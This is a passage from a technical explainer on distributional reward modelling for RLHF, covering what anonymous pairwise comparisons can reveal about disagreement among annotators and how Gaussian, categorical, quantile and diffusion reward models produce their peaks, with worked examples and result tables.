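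The way a developer constructs the pairs can also cause a misfit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. A dataset can violate this condition if, for example, someone writes each chosen response by editing the rejected one. A misfit in that dataset might have nothing to do with the people who judged it.

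Misfits are also hard to detect. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on data that satisfied the condition and on data that didn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data satisfied the condition, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it didn't. The remaining error is a clear sign of misfit, but they could measure it only because they knew the true probabilities. In a real dataset, a pair may have only one vote. If a prompt has only two responses, as in HH-RLHF, a suitable score gap can match any split between them, so that prompt alone can't reveal a misfit.

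Under stronger assumptions, anonymous comparisons can sometimes reveal what each group prefers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model over the same five or more responses, the exact vote shares determine both groups' scores and sizes in almost all cases. Exactly opposite groups are among the exceptions, as the 70/30 calculation shows. Nearly opposite groups can be identified in theory, but their vote shares are so close to those of other populations that telling them apart could take an enormous amount of data.

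### Disagreement, noise and hidden ties

Saravanan and colleagues make no assumptions about scores or the number of groups, and work out everything that can be inferred from one vote share. As before, each person has a number from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A). The average of these numbers across people is μ, and their variance, τ, measures persistent disagreement. α is the share of judgements that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it, because the person saw a tie, couldn't compare the responses or didn't want to answer. The researchers assume that people forced to choose in this situation pick at random.

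The votes determine μ, because A's share is (1 + μ)/2. They only limit the other two quantities:

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

Every combination of non-negative α and τ within these limits is possible. To see where the limits come from, suppose someone would answer "neither" a fraction a of the time. Only the remaining answers can favour A or B, so this person's number is at most 1 − a from zero. Averaging over everyone gives the first limit. For the second, squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size, so the average of the squares is at most 1 − α. The variance is that average minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ².

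Persistent disagreement reaches its upper limit when the population consists of people who always choose A, people who always choose B and people who would always answer "neither". It is zero when everyone is alike. Mixing these two kinds of population gives every value in between.

At a 50/50 split, μ is zero and the limits reduce to α + τ ≤ 1. The possible combinations form a triangle, with these corners:

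| Persistent disagreement (τ) | Hidden "neither" answers (α) | What people are like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Everyone wavers, choosing A on half of occasions and B on the other half |
| 1 | 0 | Half always choose A and half always choose B |
| 0 | 1 | Everyone would answer "neither" |

A developer might average out the noise in the first case, personalise the response in the second, and ask for more information in the third. But no test on anonymous choices can reliably identify which case applies. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for any two populations with the same vote shares, every such test is wrong about one of them at least half of the time. Asking about more pairs doesn't help without further assumptions, since the populations can have the same vote shares on those pairs too.

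The three populations behind the 70% shares all have μ = 0.4, so α can be as high as 0.6 and τ as high as 0.84. With two firm groups, τ is 0.84 and α is 0. If 40% are firm and 60% have no preference, τ is 0.24 and α is 0.6. If everyone agrees but makes mistakes 30% of the time, both are 0.

Anonymous votes are more informative when they are lopsided. When votes split 95/5, μ is 0.9, so persistent disagreement can't exceed 0.19 and at most 10% of the judgements can be hidden "neither" answers. A near-unanimous vote therefore rules out a deep division over that pair. Closely split votes are harder to interpret, and they are also the ones where a developer would most want to know whether there are groups.

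Assuming that undecided people pick at random may make the data seem more informative than it is. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and pick the longer response, while the rest split evenly. The longer response then wins 70% of the vote although people with a preference are equally divided, so even μ is misleading. A high τ also wouldn't prove that people have different values. If some annotators consistently read the instructions one way and others another, their disagreement is just as persistent.

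### What a second label adds

Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards. They ask whether an M-estimator can learn the variance, across people, of the difference in reward between two given responses. This variance measures how strongly preferences conflict. An M-estimator chooses its answer by minimising a sum of losses, one for each data point. Least squares is an example, and so is the usual way of training a reward model. An estimator is consistent if its answer approaches the truth as the data grow.

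They prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate this variance from anonymous comparisons. The average of any loss over a large dataset depends on the population only through the overall vote shares. If everyone values two responses equally, the variance is 0. If half value the first response 4 units more and half the second 4 units more, the variance is 16. Both populations split 50/50, so any loss has the same minimum for both.

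Pairs of labels from the same person can overcome this limit. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how often the same person makes a particular choice in both of two comparisons. When the two comparisons are identical, the model's output shows how much the probability of that choice varies between people. This doesn't necessarily require anyone to answer the same question twice, because the model can generalise from pairs of different questions.

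The last step estimates the variance of rewards from the variance of choice probabilities. This approximation works best when people's reward differences are close together. If half the people favour one response by 1 unit and the other half favour the other by 1 unit, the estimate is 0.85 and the true variance is 1. If they favour them by 4 units, the estimate is 3.7 and the true variance is 16. For an even split, the estimate can never exceed 4, however strong the conflict, so the method can detect a sharp conflict but badly understates its strength.

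Saravanan and colleagues likewise prove that repeated labels from the same person determine τ, while a "neither" option determines α. They simulated three kinds of questions (mostly noise, mostly persistent disagreement and mostly hidden ties) with matching vote shares. A rule that used 512 anonymous choices per question did little better than chance at telling them apart. Repeats alone couldn't separate noise from hidden ties, and the "neither" option alone couldn't separate noise from persistent disagreement. With both, the rule identified all three kinds reliably. The simulated people followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so the simulation tests the mathematics but doesn't show how real annotators behave.

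Two labels per person still aren't enough to determine average utility to users, which Aiyer and Shao (2026) use to rank AI models in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Two answers to the same question from each person reveal the average and variance of people's choice probabilities. Average utility also depends on finer detail in the distribution of those probabilities, and each extra repeat reveals a little more of this detail.

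The number of repeats needed in the worst case grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. An obvious method is to estimate each person's utilities within the allowed range and average them, but these estimates are biased, so the number of repeats it needs grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². If the gap becomes ten times smaller, this method needs at least about a hundred times as many repeats, while the best methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats.

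Real datasets often contain few labels per person. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes were not necessarily about the same prompt. Even knowing who gave each label isn't always enough. Kang (2026) proves in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that learning individual preferences is efficient only if users are diverse enough to cover every dimension of reward that could change which response is best.

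### What remains possible

All of these limits apply to choices between two responses when each person's answers aren't linked. Slightly different questions can avoid them. If the developer asks each person for their favourite of A, B and C, people in the first population in the opening example name only A and C, those in the second name only B and C, and the coin-flippers name all three equally often. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, with weighted features, unlimited people and some mild conditions, one such choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights. Comparisons can also reveal more if they include reference responses whose value everyone agrees on, because the share of people who prefer A to each reference shows how A's scores are spread.

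The limits also don't apply to differences that are visible in the prompt. If beginners and experts phrase their questions differently, a reward model can learn from anonymous data that short answers suit one kind of question and long answers the other. But it would score answers differently depending on the prompt, and the reward distribution for each answer could still have a single peak.

The proofs also don't show that the peaks in a trained model are false, since a model with the right assumptions built in may place them correctly. But its accuracy on anonymous comparisons can't confirm the peaks when a model with different peaks, or none, would predict the same votes. Confirming them requires other evidence. Saravanan and colleagues suggest keeping anonymous choices as the main source of data and collecting repeated labels on a smaller sample of questions.

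## Gaussian and categorical reward distributions

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning to detect disagreement from anonymous comparisons alone. Training adjusts each response's reward distribution until the distributions predict people's choices well. The method has Gaussian and categorical versions, but only the categorical version can produce more than one mode.

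### The Gaussian version

For each response, the network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than a random draw from B's. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². If the annotator chose A, the loss is therefore

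$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. It does the job that the logistic function does in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose A and B have mean rewards of 1 and 0, and both standard deviations are 1. The model predicts that A wins 76% of the time. If A's standard deviation rises to 3, the prediction falls to 62%. Shrinking the gap between the means to 0.45 would have the same effect, so we can't tell from votes on this pair alone whether A is contested or just close to B in quality. Comparisons with other responses can help, because a response with a very wide spread wins about half the time against both strong and weak alternatives, while an uncontested response of middling quality beats the weak ones and loses to the strong ones.

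A Gaussian reward distribution can represent how much people disagree, but it can't show two modes because a normal distribution has only one peak. If half of the population values a response at 4 and half at 0, the normal curve with the right mean and spread peaks at 2, a score that nobody would give.

### The categorical version

Here the network has ten outputs, which it converts into probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. These probabilities can form any shape, including one with several peaks. To predict a comparison, the model goes through all 100 combinations of a score for A and a score for B, and adds up the probability of those in which A wins. If the annotator chose A, the loss is

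$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_A(i)\,p_B(j)\,w_{ij}$$

where w is 1 if A's score is higher, 1/2 if the scores are equal and 0 if B's is higher. For example, let A have a 50% chance of the lowest score and a 50% chance of the highest, and let B have a 20% chance of the lowest score and an 80% chance of the second lowest. A wins whenever it gets the highest score, which contributes 0.5. Both get the lowest score 10% of the time, and half of that counts as a win, so the total is 0.55.

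This formula depends only on the order of the ten scores. Spacing them unevenly would not change the loss, so the distance between two peaks has no meaning by itself. An empty gap between the peaks is informative only if other responses have scores inside it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small term to the loss that favors spreading probability across the ten scores, because this made training more stable. The term pushes the predicted distribution towards flat when the comparisons don't determine its shape. Some of the width of a fitted distribution may therefore come from this term.

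### What independent draws leave out

Both versions draw the two scores independently, which discards the information about who holds which view, as with the generous and strict annotators earlier.

The consequences are easiest to see in the Gaussian version. If people's scores for A and B have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

and the loss sets ρ to zero. Let both standard deviations be 1 and the means differ by 0.5. With no correlation, A wins 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, which could arise if the same people like both responses, A wins 87% of the time. A model that assumes independence can match 87% by reducing both standard deviations to about 0.32. It would then report little disagreement about either response, when in fact people disagree a lot about both and agree about which is better.

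Adding a correlation to the model wouldn't solve this without better data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a Gaussian model that includes all the correlations between responses, and proves that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations predict the same pairwise votes. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the spreads and correlations are.

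### Detecting conflict

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data with known values. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. If a is below 0.8, everyone values the alternative at a. If a is 0.8 or more, the value is 2a or 0 with equal chance, depending on the hidden context, so the true distribution has two peaks. They report that their models output high-variance distributions for these alternatives, but don't claim to have recovered the two peaks.

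The Gaussian version couldn't have recovered separate modes, but it can still fit most of the votes. A contested alternative beats each uncontested one exactly half the time, because its value is equally likely to be above or below all of them. A single, very wide normal curve also predicts a win rate of about 50% against each of them. Predicting these votes well is therefore weak evidence of two modes.

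Even the correct distributions wouldn't fit all of the votes. For example, suppose two contested alternatives are worth 0.9 and 1.0 in one hidden context and nothing in the other, and the contexts are equally likely. The second alternative always wins in the first context and wins half the time in the other, so it wins 75% of the time overall. Independent draws from the two correct distributions predict 62.5%.

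The next test used HH-RLHF, with the instruction to judge helpfulness or harmlessness as the hidden context. To measure how much the hidden context matters across a dataset, the researchers adapted r², the share of variance that a regression explains:

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means}+\text{average variance within the distributions}}$$

A low value indicates that much of the variation in scores comes from something other than the text of the prompt and response.

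| Training labels | r², Gaussian version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, since r² was lowest when the training data mixed the two instructions. But a developer with only a mixed dataset would have nothing to compare the value with, and so would not know whether it was low. The Gaussian version gave 0.53 for the mixed data, and the categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone. The measure also counts random error and differences between labellers as hidden context. GPT-3.5, which relabelled half of the data, agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it followed the same instruction.

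Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the distributions to make the reward model more cautious. They ranked replies by the 0.01 quantile rather than the mean. This is the score that a reply has a 1% chance of falling below, and in a normal distribution it is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For example, a harmful reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would get −1.33, while a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would get −0.20, so the refusal would rank higher despite its lower mean.

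The table shows results for models trained on both kinds of label and tested on the same 187 pairs of safe and harmful replies as in the single-score test.

| Model and ranking rule | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
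| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When replies were ranked by mean reward, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. Ranking by the lower quantile instead cut the categorical model's harmful preferences from 60 to 25 out of 187, with no loss of agreement on helpfulness. This suggests that the model often gave harmful replies wide distributions.

However, the rule needs only a measure of spread. It doesn't identify which instruction produced the low scores, or whether the low scores for two different replies have the same source. The researchers could interpret the conflict as helpfulness against harmlessness because they had built it into the data. The rule also penalises every contested response, including good ones. In the college example, showing the grant information leaves most students 1 unit worse off and the rest 10 units better off. The 0.01 quantile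 for showing it is −1, below the 0 for leaving it out, so a cautious chatbot would still not mention the grant.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence from human annotators in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained distributional models on every annotator's label in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. They then measured how well the models distinguished pairs that divided the annotators from pairs on which they agreed, using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5. The distributional models scored 0.16 higher than ordinary reward models. As in HH-RLHF, the models detected disagreement but did not sort the annotators into groups.

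### Category labels from a crowd

Another approach is to train a reward model directly on the distribution of human judgements. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses six categories that combine helpfulness (helpful, neutral or not helpful) with harm (harmless or harmful). The target for each response is the share of people who put it in each category. If 60% call a response helpful and harmless and 40% call it helpful and harmful, the model should output those shares.

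This avoids having to infer a distribution from comparisons, but it requires labels that ordinary preference datasets don't have. Many people must judge each response on its own, using the same categories. Li and colleagues lacked such data, so they used a commercial language model to estimate how a diverse population would divide over each of 24,000 responses. They then had the model label responses in the role of individual characters, such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager, and added those labels to the estimates. The distributions in the experiment are therefore a language model's estimates of human disagreement.

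Li and colleagues measure error by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution over categories into the correct one. Each category has a reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless to −3 for unhelpful and harmful, and the distance between two categories is the difference between their rewards. Wrongly putting 10% of people in a distant category thus increases the loss more than putting them in a nearby one. But "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so confusing them doesn't increase the loss. The model can't learn from this loss to distinguish people who find a response useless from people who find it useful and dangerous, which is the kind of conflict that HH-RLHF contains.

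When Li and colleagues train a language model, they reduce the distribution to its average reward, so a response that half of people call helpful and harmless and half call unhelpful and harmful gets −1, the same as one that everybody calls useless but harmless. When human judges picked the best of five models' answers to prompts from another dataset, they chose the model trained with this method 29.7% of the time and the one trained with an ordinary reward model 17.0%. That is evidence of better answers on average, but it has little bearing on whether the predicted distributions were right.

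### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Even when a Gaussian model predicts every comparison perfectly, its means and standard deviations are not uniquely determined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to all the means leaves every prediction the same, as does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, if A and B have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, A wins 76% of the time, and it still does if all four numbers are ten times larger.

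Neither change affects r², because it is a ratio of variances. But ordinary datasets only compare responses to the same prompt, so a model could also add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. This would change how much the means vary across the dataset, and therefore change r². As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, scores are comparable only between responses connected by similar training comparisons. When a model gives one prompt's responses a wider spread of scores than another's, the difference depends partly on how the network happens to generalise.

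Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels for each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. These amount to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and the response has probabilities q₁ and q₂ of exceeding them, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

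where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. Say the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 90% of people place a response above the first and 30% above the second. Then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −0.52, so the standard deviation is about 1.11 and the mean about 0.42. With two equations and two unknowns, no other normal distribution fits.

The solution assumes that the distribution is normal. Suppose half of people value a response at 1 and half at −1, and the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5. Half of people then place the response above both thresholds and half place it below both, so the formula for σ divides by zero. No normal curve fits these data, and training a model to fit one will make the curve wider and wider. Two thresholds can determine the mean and spread of a normal distribution, but a model with only one peak can't represent both groups as separate peaks.

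In simulations with known means and spreads, the extra labels let the model recover both much better than comparisons alone did. Each simulated label came from a random draw from the response's true distribution, so the labels carried information about the spread. In the experiments on real preference data, the labels came from Skywork, an existing reward model, and from two DeepSeek language models that graded each response on six qualities. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's scores.

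They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table gives the accuracy of models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and of each label source used alone.

| Model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Label source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 79.4% | – |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 78.7% | – |
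| Two thresholds, Skywork labels | 82.1% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| Two thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels | 78.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Two thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels | 80.4% | 83.8% | 81.7% |

The threshold labels improved accuracy in both datasets, while the plain Gaussian model did about as well as the Bradley–Terry model. The advantage over the plain Gaussian model almost disappeared with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on another dataset, HelpSteer2. Fang and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, and found that ranking them by a lower quantile improved the results, as judged by a separate reward model.

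These gains may have little to do with fixing the scale. Most of the label sources are better judges than the models they helped to train, so the new models may simply have learned from them what a good response looks like. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have been a useful comparison, but the experiments didn't include one. (The last row shows that copying can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on HelpSteer3 beat its own label source.)

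The AI labels also contain no direct information about human disagreement. Each source gave each response one score, so a spread fitted to these labels reflects how hard it is to predict that source's score. Only the votes on pairs carry information about human disagreement, and Fang and colleagues discarded the pairs with evenly split votes. Their theorem would apply more directly if many people had labelled each response.

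### Recovering the shape from reference responses

Several reference responses with different agreed values can reveal more than the distribution's mean and spread, because they show how much of the distribution lies between each value and the next.

Consider a response that is worth 1 to half of the population and −1 to the other half, and a second response whose value across people follows a standard normal distribution. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a Gaussian reward model with the right numbers would describe them identically. Four references can tell them apart:

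| Value of the reference | Share who prefer the response worth 1 or −1 | Share who prefer the normally distributed response |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 98% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |

The same share of people prefer the first response to each of the two middle references, so nobody values it between −0.5 and 0.5. Half of the population values it below that range and half above. For the second response, the share drops from 69% to 31%, so 38% of people value it within that range. A hundred votes per reference would usually be enough to see the difference, and they could all be anonymous.

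This assumes that people always choose the response they value more. If each person instead follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same values, the shares for both responses are 84%, 60%, 40% and 16%, to the nearest percentage point. With this random error, a developer would need tens of thousands of votes per reference to detect the two peaks. The difference is larger when the conflict is stronger. A response worth 4 to half of people and −4 to the other half beats the reference at −2 about 56% of the time, compared with 68% for a response whose values are normally distributed with the same mean and spread.

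Ordinary preference datasets rarely allow this kind of test. A prompt often has only two responses, as in HH-RLHF, and few people judge each pair. A response to another prompt can't serve as a reference, because annotators don't compare responses across prompts. When a dataset contains a third or fourth response to the same prompt, people may disagree about those too.

A developer could build suitable references by writing responses to one prompt that range from plainly bad to excellent. Near-unanimous anonymous votes could confirm that people rank them in the same order, but wouldn't show how far apart they are in value. If the two middle references were almost equal in value, the gap between them would be too narrow to separate two peaks.

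## Quantile and diffusion models: where their modes come from

Comparisons reveal little about the shape of a reward distribution, but pointwise ratings, which score one response on an absolute scale, can show it directly. If half of the people who rate a response give it 0 and half give it 4, the ratings have two peaks. Dorka's quantile model and the main version of Wang and colleagues' diffusion model both learn their distributions from ratings. But in the data behind both models, at most one person rated the helpfulness of each response. A peak in the output therefore can't come from two people's ratings of the same response, and we have to look at how each model works to find its source.

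### Nineteen percentiles of nineteen attributes

Dorka freezes a reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fits linear regressions to its internal representation of a prompt and response. The regressions use ratings from eight public datasets to learn to predict scores on nineteen attributes, including helpfulness, safety and code readability. Each attribute has nineteen regressions, one for every fifth percentile of the rating from the 5th to the 95th, where an ordinary regression would predict only the average.

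Each regression finds its percentile by penalising errors unequally. For percentile τ, written as a fraction, the loss for predicting q when the rating is y is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

At the 90th percentile, the loss for a prediction that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for each rating above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for each rating below q. These effects balance when a share τ of the ratings lies below q.

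A peak appears in the output as a bunch of percentiles with nearly the same value. If half of the ratings are 0 and half are 1, the 5th to 45th percentiles are all 0 and the 55th to 95th are all 1. Two peaks within one attribute are therefore easy to represent, as long as each holds well over 5% of the ratings. (The regressions are separate, so the predicted 60th percentile can come out below the 55th, a fault that Wang and colleagues criticise.)

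The method uses comparisons only in the second stage. A small gating network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The model then takes the weighted average of the attributes' percentiles to get the final distribution. Dorka trains the gating network with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, using the mean of that distribution as the score, and leaves the percentile regressions unchanged. If some people care more about safety on a given prompt and others more about helpfulness, the comparisons can only move the model towards one compromise set of weights.

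### Averaging quantiles is not mixing distributions

Dorka calls the final output a mixture distribution, but the formula averages quantiles, which is a different operation:

$$Q(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau)$$

Here Q_m(τ) is the value at percentile τ for attribute m, and g_m is the attribute's weight. A mixture would instead give each attribute's whole distribution a share g_m of the total probability.

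Suppose a response scores well on helpfulness, around +1, and badly on safety, around −1. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two attributes have equal weight.

| Percentile | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of the quantiles | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.67 | −1.33 | −0.33 | −1.26 |
| 25th | 0.87 | −1.13 | −0.13 | −1.00 |
| 50th | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
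| 75th | 1.13 | −0.87 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 95th | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 1.26 |

The mixture has peaks at −1 and +1 and almost nothing between them. Averaging the quantiles gives a single normal curve with its peak at 0, a score the response gets on neither attribute. Dorka criticises ordinary reward models for this kind of in-between score.

Statisticians have long known about this difference from combining forecasts. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaging the quantiles of normal distributions always gives another normal distribution, while averaging their probabilities can give several peaks. Both methods produce the same mean, but averaging quantiles leaves out the spread that comes from the distance between the individual means. In the example, averaging quantiles gives a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1.02, so the model wouldn't even mark the response as contested.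 *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that quantile averaging preserves shape, so if all the inputs are shifted and stretched copies of one curve, the output is one too.

Two peaks within a single attribute can survive, though they move closer together. If half of the raters give safety a 0, half give it a 1 and everyone gives helpfulness 0.5, equal weights produce peaks at 0.25 and 0.75. If safety has a weight of only 1/19, the peaks are about 0.05 apart, and a little spread in the other attributes will hide them. In general, let f(τ) be the height of the final distribution's density at percentile τ, and f_m(τ) the height of attribute m's density at the same percentile. Then

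$$\frac{1}{f(\tau)}=\sum_m \frac{g_m}{f_m(\tau)}$$

A valley in one attribute makes that attribute's term large at the valley's percentile. The valley remains if this term outweighs changes in the other terms, which is most likely when the attribute has a high weight or when several attributes have valleys at the same percentile.

Averaging can also create peaks that correspond to nobody's view. Suppose 70% of people find a response unhelpful but safe, and 30% find it helpful but unsafe, with scores of 0 and 1 on each attribute. If both attributes count equally, each person's own overall score is 0.5. The quantile model produces three peaks:

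| Percentiles | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 30th | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30th to 70th | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above the 70th | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula assumes that someone at the 20th percentile on helpfulness is also at the 20th percentile on safety. In this population, people who rate one attribute low rate the other high, so 60% of the predicted distribution consists of overall scores that nobody has.

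### What the ratings contain

Dorka took the nineteen attributes from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). That paper's model, ArmoRM, has the same two stages but predicts one number per attribute. Five of the attributes come from HelpSteer, where 200 people in the United States rated responses. Another five come from UltraFeedback, the largest source, where GPT-4 rated them, and five more come from a coding dataset that also uses a language model as the judge. So for most of the attributes, a predicted distribution describes variation in a language model's scores.

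The HelpSteer ratings do come from people, but only one annotator rated each response, according to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the dataset's successor. A model trained on these ratings has to estimate the spread of ratings for one response from the ratings of others that look similar.

The predicted distribution can have two peaks even when raters don't disagree. Suppose the frozen network represents correct and incorrect solutions to some type of puzzle in the same way. In the training data, half of these solutions were correct and got a 4, and half were wrong and got a 0. The best prediction for a new solution of this type then has one peak at 0 and one at 4, although every competent rater would give that solution the same score. Both the quantile model and the rating-trained diffusion model, which uses the same ratings, can have this problem.

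### Results for the quantile model

On RewardBench, Dorka's model scored 91.2 and ArmoRM scored 90.8. The quantile model was ahead on ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning, but behind on safety, with 91.1 against 92.2. Dorka suspects that the gain comes from better handling of conflicting annotations, but this is hard to tell because the benchmark uses only the mean of each distribution and the two models also differ in their training loss. The 0.4-point lead is therefore very weak evidence about the distributions' modes.

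Dorka also used the reward model to train a language model to avoid risk. The reward for a response was the average of −e^(−λr) over its predicted scores r, which penalises low scores more than it rewards high ones. With λ at 1, a response with equal peaks at 0 and 2 gets −0.57, while one predicted to score exactly 1 gets −0.37. The risk-averse language model had higher predicted scores from the 5th to the 25th percentile than one trained on the mean score, and about the same mean.

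The quantile model supplied both the rewards for training and the scores for this comparison, so the comparison doesn't measure whether people would see fewer bad responses. The method also misses conflicts between attributes. A response with +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety gets −1.02, the same as a response with scores around 0 on both. A true mixture would give the first response −1.57.

None of Dorka's experiments counted the modes or compared them with people's opinions, and training on raw conflicting labels remained future work.

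### How noise becomes a score

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the rating-trained version of Wang and colleagues' model, each training step takes a real rating r₀ and blends it with random noise ε from a standard normal distribution:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of noise. As ᾱ falls from near 1 to near 0, the rating goes from almost intact to almost entirely lost. A small network with 12 million parameters takes the noisy rating, the noise level and a frozen reward model's representation of the text, and learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the original rating.

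Suppose half the ratings of a certain kind of response are +1 and half are −1. When ᾱ is 0.5 and the noisy value is 0.5, the original rating is about four times as likely to be +1 as −1, so the best estimate of it is 0.61. When the noisy value is −0.5, the best estimate is −0.61. To produce a score, the model starts with a number that is pure noise and removes the noise in ten steps, each guided by such an estimate. In this example, positive starting numbers drift to +1 and negative ones to −1. Wang and colleagues normally draw 32 starting numbers, which gives 32 scores for a response, and these scores can form any number of peaks.

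The rating-trained version learned from 569,000 examples and produces scores for all nineteen attributes at once. Another version learned from 273,000 pairwise comparisons and produces a single score. Their averages on standard benchmarks are similar (66.2 and 65.8), but their peaks come from different sources.

### Peaks from artificial targets

The training step needs a rating to add noise to, and comparisons don't provide one. Wang and colleagues therefore invent two targets, a fixed distance apart on either side of zero. They set the distance to 1, so the preferred response gets +0.5 and the rejected response gets −0.5.

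Now suppose people compare A with B many times and choose A in a share p of the comparisons. A's target is then +0.5 in a share p of the training examples and −0.5 in the rest. The network treats these targets like real ratings. With unlimited data and perfect training on this part of the loss, A's distribution has two peaks, with probability p at +0.5 and 1 − p at −0.5. B's distribution has the same peaks with the two probabilities swapped.

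| What people are like | Share of A's distribution at +0.5 | Share at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone prefers A but makes mistakes 30% of the time | 70% | 30% |

Contradictory labels therefore create two peaks, whether the contradiction comes from conflicting preferences or from labeling errors. The sizes of the peaks reflect only the vote share. The developer chooses the distance between the peaks, so that distance doesn't indicate how strongly people feel.

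Two peaks can arise even when everyone agrees and nobody makes mistakes. If everyone ranks C above A and A above B, then A is preferred in every comparison with B and rejected in every comparison with C. If both comparisons are equally common, half of A's targets are +0.5 and half are −0.5. When people compare A equally often with each of several alternatives, the share of A's distribution at +0.5 is its average chance of winning, which is essentially its Borda count, so the two peaks contain the same information as a single score.

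Wang and colleagues also include the usual Bradley–Terry loss. This can move the peaks, but it can't separate conflict from error because it uses the same choices. A pair often has only one label, so the network has to estimate A's chance of winning from similar texts. Answers for which this is difficult will tend to get two peaks too.

### How sampling can sharpen peaks

Even when the network has learned the right distribution, the 32 scores don't follow it exactly. Wang and colleagues use classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the influence of the prompt. During training they sometimes replace the text with a blank, so the network also learns how ratings are distributed in general. Each sampling step then combines two predictions of the noise:

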